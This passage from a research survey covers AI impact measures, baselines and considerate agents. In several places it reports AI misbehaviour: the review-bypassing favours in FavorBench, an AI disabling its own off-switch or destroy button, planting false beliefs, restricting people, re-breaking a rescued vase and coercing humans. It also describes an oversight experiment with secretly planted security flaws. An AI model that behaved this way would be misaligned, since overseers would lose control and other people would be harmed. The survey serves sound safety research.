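Here λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight high enough that the system always chooses the safe action. With λ₀ = 0, λ̄ = 3 and η = 0.3, the average after 300 decisions could exceed the target by at most 11/300, or about 3.7 percentage points. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations. It requires the safe action to be truly harmless, every other action to have a penalty above zero, and the system to learn after each decision how bad the result was.

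The main experiment used 300 real software issues. For each one, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches with different amounts of effort. The experimenters secretly told it to plant a security flaw in the most thorough patch about half the time. Ten overseers running on a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, each scored every patch after seeing four randomly chosen files from the project. The patch with the least effort served as the safe action.

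| Policy | Patches with a planted flaw | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the safe patch | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

(The agent had at most 12 turns per patch, which kept the solve rates low.)

The flaw rates stay close to their targets, but this is weak evidence that the overseers detected anything. The proof would still hold if the scores were nearly random, as long as they never exactly equalled the safe action's score, because the system can always meet its target by retreating to the safe patch. In a replication with GPT-5.4 models, a single overseer was enough to hold the flaw rate at 7.1 per cent for a target of 5 per cent. The better test of the penalty is how much useful work the system still does. At the 5 per cent target, it solved 2.3 percentage points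 more issues than it would have by always playing safe, out of a possible gain of 17 points.

The results were better in *Hero of Kendrickstone*, a text adventure in which players can lie, steal and hurt people to get ahead. With a target of 10 per cent, the rate of avoidable ethical violations fell from 21.5 to 10.9 per cent, and the average reward fell only from 54 to 49. Overman and Bayati also compared the adjustable weight directly with fixed-weight AUP, using Q-values for both, in a grid world where the number of animals the agent might harm rose and fell with the seasons. At nearly equal rates of harm, the agent with the adjustable weight earned a reward of 70, and the agent with the fixed weight earned 62.

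Tuning λ from bad outcomes works only if people survive them, and Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method controls a long-run rate and is less suited to rare disasters. The method also loses the original attraction of this approach, because the overseers score the main agent's actions from outside and, in the text adventure, were instructed to look for harm, dishonesty and unfairness.

### Whether agents know what their tools do

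An agent that measures its own impact has to predict what its actions will do. The agent that wiped PocketOS's database apparently made no such prediction. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) tested how small language models handle this kind of prediction in a simulated office with a calendar, a mailbox and a task list. Each tool is declared as one that only reads data, one that makes a change someone can correct later, or one that does something irreversible, such as deleting an event or sending an email. The models were instructed to ask before any irreversible action.

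Qwen3-4B, a small open model, took 94 irreversible actions without confirmation in 498 tasks. It requested confirmation before about two-thirds of deletions but rarely before sending an email. After training on examples from the same office, it completed 99 per cent of the tasks and broke none of the safety rules.

The habit of asking first didn't carry over well to a simulated online shop with unfamiliar tools. The untrained model paid, cancelled or refunded without asking 7 times in 547 tasks, while the trained versions did so between 24 and 37 times. When a customer wanted to buy something, the trained versions paid without asking in roughly half the tasks or more. The researchers then trained a version that could read each tool's declared effect in its description, which reduced the number from 24 to 19, a difference that could be chance. They conclude that the models had learned to associate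 asking with the names of particular tools.

Kovalenko and Redchych studied behaviour and didn't compute an impact measure, so the connection to AUP is an inference. A model may know that a payment is final and still not ask before making it. But if it has learned "ask before using *delete event*" rather than "ask before doing anything final", we have little reason to trust its estimate of what an unfamiliar tool would change. An AUP penalty calculated from that estimate could be close to 0 for an irreversible refund.

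Larger models are presumably better at this, but they have related problems. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a 2026 study by Li in which frontier agents repeated an action in 56 to 74 per cent of episodes where the first attempt was still in progress or the request had arrived twice. An agent that doesn't know whether its first payment succeeded can't tell how much a second one would change.

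## Measuring impact from the viewpoints of those affected

A shop loses money when an agent pays the same refund twice, even if the agent can still do everything it could do before. Side effects matter mainly because they affect other parties, which suggests measuring impact from those parties' viewpoints. Amodei and colleagues came close to this view in 2016, when they called avoiding side effects a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, the harms that one party's actions impose on others.

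A measure of the agent's own abilities can miss these harms because other parties have different abilities. Suppose a care robot with a long arm tidies a wheelchair user's medicine onto the top shelf. The robot can fetch the medicine as easily as before, so its auxiliary goals are no harder to achieve, but the resident can no longer reach it. A measure based on the resident's abilities would detect this loss, but designers would need information about other people that they don't need when measuring impact from the agent's own viewpoint.

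### The largest difference to anyone

One early proposal tries to cover everybody without listing them. Armstrong and Levinstein ask how much it matters to know whether the AI was switched on. If the AI has a low impact, this fact should tell us no more about how well things will go than many other facts would. Their formula takes a large set of utility functions and finds the one to which the AI makes the biggest expected difference:

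R = max over u′ and S of |E(u′ | S, X) − E(u′ | S, not X)|

X is again the event that the AI is switched on, u′ is any utility function in the set, and E is an expected value. S is any selection from a long list of facts that could be true whether or not the AI is on.

The facts in S help catch effects that cancel out on average. Suppose an AI's irrigation scheme raises a farmer's utility by 5 in a wet year and lowers it by 5 in a dry one, and the two are equally likely. The expected difference is 0. But if S includes the fact that the year is dry, the difference is 5, so R is at least 5.

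Armstrong and Levinstein want the set to contain more or less everything humans may care about. They suggest that the AI, or some other superintelligence, could select a class of functions that probably includes those of all actual and potential humans. Designers would then add various others to cover any gaps, and remove any function that directly rewards the AI for being on or off.

Nobody has to work out which function belongs to whom. The boat owner by the canal has some protection as long as one function in the set values a navigable canal. But the formula only makes sense if all the functions share a scale. Otherwise, whichever function has the largest values will almost always determine R.

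Putting every function on a scale from 0 to 1 fixes this but leaves another problem. If the set includes the function of someone who cares only about whether a particular inbox is free of spam, an AI that filters that inbox could score close to 1, about the same as an AI that destroys the world. The set therefore has to include every serious human concern but leave out such obsessions, and choosing it takes a good deal of knowledge about people.

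### Considerate agents

*Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) adds other parties' prospects directly to the agent's reward. In its basic set-up, the agent acts alone until it finishes and the others act afterwards, roughly as when a household robot works while the residents are out.

The agent starts with a list of possible value functions and a probability P(V) for each. The functions on the list can belong to different people, or they can be different guesses about one person, so the agent doesn't even need to know how many people there are. While it works, it receives its ordinary reward r₁ multiplied by a coefficient α₁. On the step that ends its work, in state s′, it receives

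α₁ r₁ + γ α₂ Σ P(V) V(s′)

Alamdari and colleagues call α₁ and α₂ *caring coefficients*. The agent ignores everyone else when α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0, and ignores its own task when α₁ = 0. The value functions can reflect what people will do rather than the best they could do, so this approach can use the prediction version of attainable utility.

The sum in this formula is an average over the list. Two other versions replace it:

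- *Worst case*: the lowest V(s′) of any function with a probability above zero.
- *Losses only*: Σ P(V) min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the state before the agent started.

An example with a doll shows how these measures differ. Several agents enter a grid at different points, and each wants to play with the doll and leave it somewhere for the next. Every step carries a penalty of 1. If the first agent uses the average, it leaves the doll close to most of the others. If it uses the worst case, it leaves the doll where the farthest agent's walk is as short as possible. If it counts only losses, it leaves the doll where it found it, because moving it would give one of the others a longer walk.

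The worst-case version ignores probabilities once they are above zero, so a one-in-a-million guess about somebody's wishes can decide what the agent does. The losses-only version still lets an agent break a person's vase and make up for it with a favour, as long as V for that person ends up no lower than it started. Relative reachability would penalise the agent for the vase, as it did for the destroyed sushi. Here the person's own viewpoint seems the better guide, provided that V reflects it.

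Rewarding the agent at the end can also give it a reason never to finish. If its work will leave other people worse off, it can avoid the final penalty by carrying on forever. Alamdari and colleagues prove that the best policy finishes with probability 1 if there is no discounting, every step incurs a penalty, and the agent always has some way to finish. If the agent never finished, the step penalties would add up without limit.

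### Two agents and one key

Alamdari and colleagues tested these ideas in Craft World, a small grid in which agents gather materials and build things. In one experiment, two agents each have to make a box and leave. Each needs wood, a hammer and the only key to the factory. Both agents move at the same time, so the first receives a share of the second's reward at every step instead of an extra reward at the end. The second agent follows a fixed routine, and if the key is missing, the agent waits until someone returns it.

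| Weight on the second agent (α₂) | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

We can derive both thresholds from the rewards. With α₁ = 1, the first agent maximises its own reward plus α₂ times the other's. Leaving with the key is worth −24 − 123α₂, and returning it on the way out is worth −25 − 33α₂. These are equal when 90α₂ = 1, so the first threshold is 1/90. Waiting is worth −33 − 25α₂, which is better than returning the key only when 8α₂ > 8, so the second threshold is 1.

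By returning the key, the first agent loses 1 and spares the second a loss of 90. A designer can therefore choose almost any weight between 1/90 and 1 and get sensible behaviour, much as the good measure in the vase example left a wide range for μ. With a weight above 1, the first agent gives up 8 so that the second can gain 8, which leaves the total unchanged.

More care can even make the total worse. In a version where the agents take turns, the first agent can also carry extra wood and a spare hammer to the factory for the second. The first agent loses 12 by leaving the wood. With a high enough weight, it leaves the wood anyway, even though the second agent could have fetched its own materials while losing no more than 12.

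### Combining viewpoints at the canal

Craft World has only one other agent to consider, but the canal case has two. If the robot blocks the canal, the boat owner loses 8 and the farmer gains 5, so the robot needs a rule for combining the two changes. The next table applies four rules to the original case and three variations, and gives the worst-off party's attainable utility before and after the blockage.

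| Parties affected | Sum of changes | Total losses | Largest change for anyone | Worst-off party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One boat owner, one farmer | −3 | 8 | 8 | 4 → 2 |
| One boat owner, two farmers | +2 | 8 | 8 | 4 → 2 |
| Ten boat owners, one farmer | −75 | 80 | 8 | 4 → 2 |
| One farmer, no boats | +5 | 0 | 5 | 4 → 9 |

Adding up the changes lets the robot sacrifice one person for others. The total discourages blocking in the original case, but a second farmer is enough to make blocking a net benefit, even though the boat owner loses just as much as before.

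If the robot counts only losses, no number of farmers who benefit can make up for the boat owner's loss of 8. With a weight of 1, the robot blocks the canal only if its task is worth more than 8. It is free to help the farmer when there are no boats, but it gains nothing by doing so.

The largest change for anyone is also 8 in the original case. Armstrong and Levinstein's formula measures impact by this largest change, and Naiff and Goel's cautious rule works the same way. This protects a lone victim but ignores the number of victims. If the task were worth 10, the robot would block the canal whether this ruined one boat owner or ten. A robot that counted total losses would not block it if that ruined ten. The largest-change rule also penalises the robot for helping the lone farmer, because a gain of 5 is still a change.

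Considering only the worst-off party protects people near the bottom but permits large losses for people above them. Suppose the blockage left the boat owner with 5 instead of 2. Blocking the canal would then raise the lowest utility from 4 to 5, so the rule would favour it even though it halves the boat owner's prospects.

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, apply their method to people with different values. They give each person or group its own caring coefficient, and suggest larger coefficients for people with poorer prospects. Voting could settle what a group wants. In their example, a robot chef in a shared student kitchen should clean up, leave some milk for others and protect students with severe allergies.

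The allergies show why a plain sum isn't enough. Suppose a peanut sauce improves dinner by 1 for each of forty-nine students and worsens it by 40 for the fiftieth, who is allergic. The sum is +9, so the robot makes the sauce. A higher coefficient for the fiftieth student prevents this, but someone has to know about the allergy to set it. Whoever sets the coefficients also has a lot of power over the people in the kitchen. Alamdari and colleagues (2021) warn that someone could use the same method to make an agent deliberately harm others.

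### One person's loss against another's

All four rules assume that the boat owner's and the farmer's scales match. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that different agents' rewards can have very different scales, and that coefficients to correct for this may be hard to find. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and argues that any comparison between people needs a moral justification, which utility theory can't provide by itself.

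Designers could avoid the comparison by using only rankings. *Policy Aggregation* (2024) adapts voting rules so that an agent can choose a policy, meaning a complete plan of behaviour, based on how each person ranks the possible policies. People don't have to say how much better one policy is than another.

With only two options, rankings discard too much information. The boat owner and one farmer would tie, and two farmers would outvote the boat owner even if each gained only 0.1. Rankings carry more information when there are many options. If the boat owner ranks blocking the canal last of a hundred plans and the farmers rank it fortieth, a voting rule can take account of the difference.

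Another approach is to measure something with a natural scale. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, consider a wide range of goals a person might have and estimate the discounted probability that the person will achieve each one. These numbers always lie between 0 and 1, so nobody can dominate the result by having enormous utilities. The AI needs a model of how people behave when they have a given goal, but it doesn't need to know which goals they actually have.

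Heitzig and Potham then combine each person's probabilities into a measure of power in bits. Someone who can be sure of achieving any one of four goals has 2 bits of power, and someone with only one achievable goal has 0. If I is a person's power, the power of the whole group is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum is over people, and ξ (xi) sets how strongly the measure protects those with the least power. Suppose ξ = 3 and everyone has 1 bit of power, so each person contributes 1/8 to the sum. Taking away one person's bit raises their contribution to 1, an increase of 7/8. Giving another person unlimited power can lower the sum by at most 1/8, so even unlimited gains for seven other people can't make up for one person's loss.

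This measure protects the boat owner far better than adding up utilities, but it still requires a moral judgement. It gives two people the same power if they can achieve the same number of goals, even if one of them has just lost the only goal they cared about. The result also depends on how designers list the goals. If they replace "use the canal" with ten separate goals, one for each type of cargo, the blockage counts as a larger loss of power for the boat owner.

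### Finding out what others need

Considerate agents need a distribution over other people's value functions, but Alamdari and colleagues don't say how to build a realistic one. They mention observation, simulation and crowdsourcing as possible sources. They also warn that a wrong distribution may lead designers to believe a policy protects people when it doesn't.

An agent could use itself as a model of others. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) describes an agent that imagines swapping places with another party and uses its own Q-values to judge the new position. It then learns to maximise a weighted average of its own value and the imagined one. The test used a robot and a cat that could hurt each other in a small grid world. Robots that gave more weight to the cat's position harmed it less often. They also took longer to learn to survive, because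 harming the cat removes it from the grid and ends the danger it poses.

The swap works for injuries that are bad for both parties but fails when their needs differ. Bussmann and colleagues point out that a robot may be rewarded for plugging itself into a wall, while a cat would not be. Similarly, an empathic Pebblehoarder would leave a human's house full of pebbles.

The 2024 paper by Alamdari and colleagues describes a version that requires less information. The agent gets credit for finishing in a state where other people can start the things they might want to do. The kitchen robot would need to know that somebody may want porridge and that porridge takes milk, but not how much anyone likes it.

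In software, people have often already written down what they need. A team whose service relies on shared code can keep *contract tests*, which fail if a change to that code breaks the service. A designer can use these tests as a rough substitute for the team's value function.

### Favours that harm an absent team

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) used contract tests in this way to study language-model agents. Its benchmark, FavorBench, consists of ten small software projects. Each project has two agents with separate tasks, and three services whose teams are absent and can't object. Each agent can edit only its own files and has to ask a reviewer for any change to another's. The reviewer rejects harmful changes, but stops responding after two warm-up tasks.

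The other agent can still edit its own file on the first agent's behalf. Choudhury and colleagues call this a favour. It complies with the file permissions but bypasses the review. Nobody tells the agents to help each other, and they get no reward for it.

Half of the main test tasks are traps, in which the obvious change breaks an absent team's service but a careful change does not. In one, an agent needs a page-size limit of 1,000. Raising the shared limit changes it for every service, whereas adding a setting for one service harms nobody. Each trap has a harmless twin, the same task without the absent team's dependence on the shared code. The tests that agents can run still pass after a harmful change. A change counts as harmful only if an absent team's contract tests fail and undoing the change repairs them.

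Across four models, 43.7 per cent of the favours on trap tasks were harmful, although a safe alternative always existed. The rate was at most 1.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and as high as 75.2 per cent for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

Choudhury and colleagues then tried a penalty with one of the models, GPT-6 Luna, on 200 trap tasks. Agents normally earned 10 points for each test their own work passed. With the penalty, both agents also lost 10 points for each contract test that failed, and saw a record of their losses before each new task. In two other conditions, the agents lost no points but received reports on the previous task's failures. The basic report listed the failed tests and the edited files responsible. The detailed report also included the change that caused each failure. The last two columns are calculated from the percentages.

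| Condition | Tasks with a favour | Share of favours that were harmful | Harmful favours | Harmless favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty or report | 77.5% | 43.9% | 68 | 87 |
| Penalty | 70.5% | 24.1% | 34 | 107 |
| Basic report | 82.5% | 25.5% | 42 | 123 |
| Detailed report | 87.0% | 20.7% | 36 | 138 |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favours, from 68 to 34, while harmless ones rose by 20. So the agents didn't become safer just by helping less, although they did help less in some cases. In one, an agent made a harmless change without the penalty, but with the penalty it only expressed its approval and left the change to the absent reviewer.

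The experiment can't separate the effect of losing points from the effect of learning about the damage, because agents with the penalty experienced both. The reports had a similar effect on harm without any loss of points, and favours became more common. This suggests that much of the problem was that agents didn't know what the absent teams needed. A stricter rule, that agents should edit only what their own tasks require, eliminated favours. But with no reviewer available, the agents that needed help couldn't finish their work.

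The method also covers only the harms that somebody has written a test for. It resembles the losses-only rule because an agent loses points for breaking a service but gains none for improving it.

### From avoiding harm to managing people

An agent that earns reward when other people do well may start controlling what they do. In an example from both papers by Alamdari and colleagues, an AI agent and a man named Bob want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses Alice's garden. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and Alice loses 20 if someone walks on her flowers. If the agent gives Alice's welfare a weight of 0, it tramples the flowers. If the weight is 1, it walks around the garden. If the weight is 10, it accepts a penalty of 50 to build a fence, which forces Bob to go around as well.

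Whether the agent builds the fence depends on the coefficient. With a coefficient of 1, protecting the flowers from Bob is worth 20 to the agent, which is too little to justify building the fence. With a coefficient of 10, it is worth 200. The agent starts building somewhere above 2.5, depending on how many extra steps Bob has to take. Alice may be delighted, but the agent has restricted where Bob can walk without anyone asking it to.

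Protecting people's ability to act, instead of the results they get, might prevent this. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) trains assistants to increase a person's *empowerment*, which is roughly the logarithm of the number of distinguishable future states the person can reach through their own actions. Du and colleagues tested a simplified version on 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a game where players try to land a spacecraft between two flags. An AI copilot that couldn't see the flags adjusted the players' controls. Players landed successfully 17 per cent of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33 per cent with one also rewarded for empowerment.

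When the researchers put too much weight on empowerment, however, the copilot tended to override the player and hover, even though the player wanted to land. A hovering craft is easy to steer, so it can still reach many positions.

Empowering one person can disempower another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) placed an assistant, its user and a bystander in randomly generated grids. The assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27 to 96 per cent of the grids, compared with an assistant that acted at random. The highest figure was for an assistant that tried to infer its user's goal and could freeze the bystander for three steps. Adding the bystander's empowerment to the objective, with equal weight, raised it in about half of the grids where the original assistant had reduced it, but the user then received less reward.

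Heitzig and Potham work out how an AI might behave if it tried to increase everyone's power. In their simple models, it limits how many options it offers people, because having too many would lead them to make mistakes. It usually lets people pause it, but it disables a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help. They also suggest that it might give people false beliefs about each other's behaviour if this helped them coordinate. Heitzig and Potham aren't sure that these effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase human power overall. The people who wanted to use the button would probably disagree. AUP counts gains as well as losses partly to discourage an agent from protecting itself in this way.

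Counting only losses removes much of an agent's incentive to manage people, because the agent gets no credit for making anyone better off. But it may not settle the case of the fence. If Alice's starting value already assumes that Bob will trample the flowers, the fence makes Alice better off, which earns the agent no credit, and it counts as a loss for Bob. If her starting value assumes that the flowers will survive, the fence prevents a loss, so the agent still has a reason to build it.

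## What an action should be compared with

Whether a fence improves Alice's prospects depends on what would have happened to the flowers without it. Every account of impact measures a difference from some baseline, so two parties can agree on the formula and still get different numbers because they use different baselines. AI researchers mostly choose among three, and each fails in some ordinary situation.

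In a hypothetical example, a garden tank holds 100 litres at nine o'clock, and a gardener draws 10 litres an hour from it. A robot opens a tap to wash a path, which uses another 20 litres an hour. By eleven the path is clean and the tank is down to 40 litres. The robot closes the tap, and at noon the tank holds 30 litres. If the robot had left the tap running, the tank would have held 10 litres at noon.

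| Compared with | Litres in the baseline | Impact of closing the tap | Impact of leaving it open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tank at nine o'clock | 100 | 70 | 90 |
| Noon, if the robot had never acted | 70 | 40 | 60 |
| Noon, if the robot had done nothing at eleven | 10 | 20 | 0 |

A robot that minimizes its measured impact should close the tap under either of the first two baselines. Under the last one, it should let the water run, because leaving the tap open counts as doing nothing.

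To define the baselines exactly, let s₀ be the state in which the agent starts, sₜ the state after t steps, and N(s) the state that follows s if the agent does nothing for one step. At time t, the baseline is one of these:

- *Starting state*: s₀
- *Inaction*: Nᵗ(s₀), the result of doing nothing for t steps from the start
- *Stepwise inaction*: N(sₜ₋₁), the result of doing nothing instead of the latest action

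According to *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), another version of the AUP paper, each baseline assumes a different reason why the world suits people as it is. The starting-state baseline assumes that people have already arranged things well. The inaction baseline assumes that processes already under way will keep things well arranged. The stepwise baseline assumes that people will keep rearranging things in response to the agent.

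### Taking the sushi away

An agent with the starting-state baseline has a reason to stop others from changing anything. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in 2018 in a grid world of a sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries sushi towards a customer, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent only has to reach a goal square, which it can do just as quickly without touching the sushi. With this baseline and either relative reachability or AUP, the agent took the sushi off the belt, because once it is eaten, no state that includes it can be reached again.

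Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*. Their 2020 definition removes the task reward, leaving only the impact term. The agent has an incentive to interfere if some course of action then scores higher than the default, such as doing nothing.

Their smallest example has two states, which we can think of as sushi uneaten and sushi eaten. By default the first leads to the second, and nothing leads back. An agent with the future-tasks bonus, but no baseline, will keep the sushi uneaten whenever

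F(uneaten) > (1 − γ) F(eaten)

where F is the probability that each state will be the next goal. With γ = 0.9, the agent leaves the customer alone only if "eaten" is at least ten times as likely a goal as "uneaten". If the two are equally likely, it takes the sushi.

### Putting the vase back

The inaction baseline prevents this, since the customer would also have eaten the sushi if the agent had done nothing. But it creates a new problem when the task is to change what would have happened. In another of the 2018 tests, a vase is moving along the belt and will break at the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for taking it off. The vase is broken in the baseline, so the agent is then penalized at every step while the vase stays whole. With several of the penalty designs tested, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

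Undoing one's own effects in this way is called *offsetting*. It doesn't happen with every measure. If relative reachability ignores delay, the agent receives no penalty for rescuing the vase, because it could still break the vase at any time, so it has no incentive to offset the rescue.

The stepwise baseline removes the incentive by charging for the rescue only once, when it happens. One step later, the rescued vase is already part of the baseline. Turner and colleagues compared all three baselines in the small worlds they used to test AUP, with these results:

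| Baseline used by AUP | Stopping a pallet that was none of its business | Putting the rescued vase back | Disabling the off-switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Caused | Avoided | Caused |
| Inaction | Avoided | Caused | Avoided |
| Stepwise inaction | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided |

(The off-switch result for the starting state may depend on the details. In the 2018 tests by Krakovna and colleagues, every penalty with that baseline left the switch alone.)

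### Doing nothing on a bend

The stepwise baseline does best in this table, but in all of these worlds an agent can safely stand still. A car on a winding road will crash if the driver does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues point out that, under the stepwise baseline, an agent driving the car would receive no penalty for spilling coffee over the seats, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Lindner and colleagues add that the ordinary inaction baseline has the same fault if the agent takes over from a human driver while the car is moving.

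Delayed effects are another difficulty. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it lands, its breaking is what would have happened anyway, and the agent never pays. The usual repair is an *inaction rollout*, which simulates what follows if the agent acts now and then does nothing, and compares it with what follows if the agent does nothing at all. The 2018 paper gives each state a rollout value:

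RV(s) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵏ V(Nᵏ(s))

The sum runs over every future step k, starting from 0. Suppose some goal is worth 1 while a vase is whole and 0 once it breaks, with γ = 0.9. A vase on a table has a rollout value of 1. If the agent moves it to a belt where it will break two steps later, the value falls to 0.1 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.19. The agent therefore receives a penalty of 0.81 as soon as it puts the vase on the belt.

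Lindner and colleagues object that the simulation doesn't let the agent finish what it started. A robot that jumps can't plan its landing, so every jump looks like a fall. They suggest simulating the agent's actual plan instead. That would conflict with one of the sixteen properties Turner listed in 2018, that a plan should remain low-impact if someone switches the agent off halfway through. Turner questioned whether juggling bombs should count as low impact just because the juggler is good.

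Even with rollouts, the stepwise baseline gives an agent no reason to prevent harm that its earlier actions would cause. The 2020 paper describes a robot that has to open the front door to go to the shops. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase in the hall. Because of the rollout, the robot receives a penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the broken vase is the default outcome, so closing the door doesn't reduce the robot's penalty and may add to it.

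Krakovna gives a more alarming version in a 2020 post on the trade-off between baselines. A self-driving car accelerates along a straight road towards a red light, where a pedestrian is crossing. The car is penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerates. After that, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, so braking counts as a departure from the baseline.

### Good and bad undoing

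Closing the door, braking at the light and smashing the rescued vase are all offsetting. Krakovna's post uses the purpose of the task to separate desirable offsetting from undesirable. The robot should close the door, because opening it was only a means of getting to the shops, but it shouldn't smash the vase, because keeping the vase intact was the purpose of the rescue.

The 2020 paper therefore recommends returning to the ordinary inaction baseline, which permits both kinds of offsetting, and using the task reward to prevent the bad kind. If the agent gets a reward of 1 for every step on which the vase is whole, instead of a single reward for rescuing it, it has a reason to keep the vase whole. Krakovna told AXRP that the original reward was badly designed. In an early version of the test, the agent repeatedly took the vase off the belt and put it back to collect the reward again.

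Krakovna also suggests restarting the inaction baseline each time the agent earns a reward, in cases where rewards are rare and clearly mark progress. The rescued vase would then be safe, and the robot on its way to the shops would still have a reason to close the door.

Lindner and colleagues find three faults with rewarding the finished state. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also make it ignore the side effects of that work. Many tasks have no finished state, because the agent receives rewards throughout. An agent that keeps receiving rewards after the job is done has a reason to resist being switched off. They conclude that the field needs a new baseline.

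Their own suggestion uses a causal graph, a diagram of what causes what. The agent would leave alone anything that follows from reaching the goal, and could undo anything else it had changed. This handles the vase and the door correctly, but two examples that Daniel Filan and Krakovna discuss on AXRP show why it probably isn't enough. If an AI finds a cure for cancer, people live longer, and nobody wants the AI to reverse that. If it builds a nuclear power plant that causes pollution, people want it to clean up. Longer lives follow from the cure just as pollution follows from running the plant, so the graph doesn't show which effect people want.

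Krakovna accepts that separating the two may require information about human preferences, and says in the interview that how to choose the right baseline is still an open problem. Designers could try to list every good consequence in the reward, but Filan doubts this is feasible for something like a cancer cure or the internet, whose value comes from what people later do with it.

Naiff and Goel propose a compromise based on time. The agent would choose a plan for a limited period and compare it with doing nothing for that period. It would have a reason to close the door on its way out, but not to reverse a change it made years ago, which people may since have relied on when making decisions. This approach doesn't require a theory of the task's purpose. However, it would still let the agent rescue the vase and then smash it if both happened within the period, and it misses any harm that occurs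 after the period ends.

### Luck

When chance plays a part, there is more than one answer to what would have happened without the agent's action. Lindner and colleagues worry that in chaotic environments such as the weather, small effects keep growing, so almost every action gets a large penalty. They suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent's actions, so that random disturbances average out. Armstrong and Levinstein do much the same with their billions of variables.

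The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues gives a reason not to average over chance events. Suppose a visitor knocks over a vase 10 per cent of the time. The agent shouldn't stop the visitor in those cases, and it shouldn't break the vase in the other 90 per cent. Yet an agent that always stopped the visitor, then broke the vase on a random tenth of occasions, would leave the probability of a broken vase unchanged. To detect this interference, the measure has to compare two worlds in which chance events turn out the same way. Designers can do this in a simulation by reusing the random seed, the number that determines all the chance events. Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to do it outside a simulation.

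### Clinging and scapegoating

The baseline also partly determines whether an agent is held responsible for how people react to its actions. In a 2018 example from Turner, a robot pushes a vase to the left, and a human who can now reach it decides to break it. If the robot had never acted, the vase would still be whole, so the inaction baseline counts the breakage as the robot's impact. The robot can avoid the penalty by keeping the human away from the vase. Turner calls an agent *clingy* if it stops other people from having effects as well as limiting its own. A clingy agent that could predict reactions far into the future would have a reason to restrain a great many people.

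Designers could instead exclude the effects of other people's choices when measuring the agent's impact. The robot then has no reason to restrain the human, but it can get the human to do damage on its behalf. It might threaten the human, or arrange things so that the human's natural next step is to break the vase. Turner calls this *scapegoating*. The favours in FavorBench had a similar effect, since one agent could make a harmful edit for another.

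Turner illustrates the range between these extremes with a forest fire. An agent might light the fire itself, deliberately persuade someone to light it, provoke someone who then predictably lights it, or set off a long chain of events that ends with someone lighting it. In every case, the forest would not have burned if the agent had done nothing. Turner found no way to tell coercion from ordinary influence without a value judgement about which kinds of influence are acceptable, and came to think that any penalty on changes in the state of the world would face this trade-off.

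Measuring the robot's own abilities, as AUP does, only partly helps. If some of the auxiliary goals involve the vase, the human's decision changes those abilities too, and a forecast that includes the decision raises the same choice again.

### What people expected

People use a different baseline, their own expectations, to judge whether something is a big deal, as in Turner's example of the exploding sun. A gardener who never noticed the open tap expects 70 litres at noon and finds 30, a loss of 40. A colleague who watched the tap run all morning expects 10 litres and is pleased to find the same 30, a gain of 20. The gardener's expectation matches the inaction baseline, and the colleague's matches the stepwise one.

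Using expectation as the baseline also works well for the car on the bend. Passengers expect the driver to follow the road, so they notice the spilled coffee. Krakovna and colleagues considered "following the road" as a default in 2018, but found it hard to define such a default without referring to the task. A commenter on Krakovna's post suggests training a less capable agent to represent what normally happens.

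Basing a penalty on expectations has a serious weakness, though, because an agent can change what people expect. Suppose the robot warns the boat owner a week before blocking the canal. The warning lowers the owner's attainable utility from 10 to 2, so the blockage itself has no impact. A measure that also counts the warning gives the correct total of −8. But if robots had been blocking canals for as long as the owner could remember, the owner would never have expected 10, and even this measure would miss the loss.

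Krakovna resists putting norms into the baseline. When another commenter objects that killing someone by doing nothing seems different from merely failing to save them, Krakovna replies that the baseline describes what happens by default, and that a death which would have occurred without the agent isn't part of its impact. This is reasonable for a robot that happens to be passing, but less so for one that has replaced a human lifeguard and stands still while a swimmer drowns. The robot's impact is 0 if the baseline is the robot doing nothing, but it includes the swimmer's death if the baseline is a world in which nobody installed the robot, because the human lifeguard would have been on duty.

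### Baselines in later work

Later researchers haven't settled on a baseline. Turner's 2022 dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, repeats the case for the stepwise baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) also adopts it, because it penalises an agent only once for each action and never for doing nothing. The door example shows that both features can be faults.

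Others replace inaction with a course of action that someone has approved. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a 2021 proposal by Kosoy that judges an agent's performance against how well things would go if it always handed its decisions to a human. Overman and Bayati use a similar reference point in an impact penalty, a safe action that can also mean deferring to a person. Deferring to a human suits the car better than inaction does, as long as the human is awake and ready to take the wheel.

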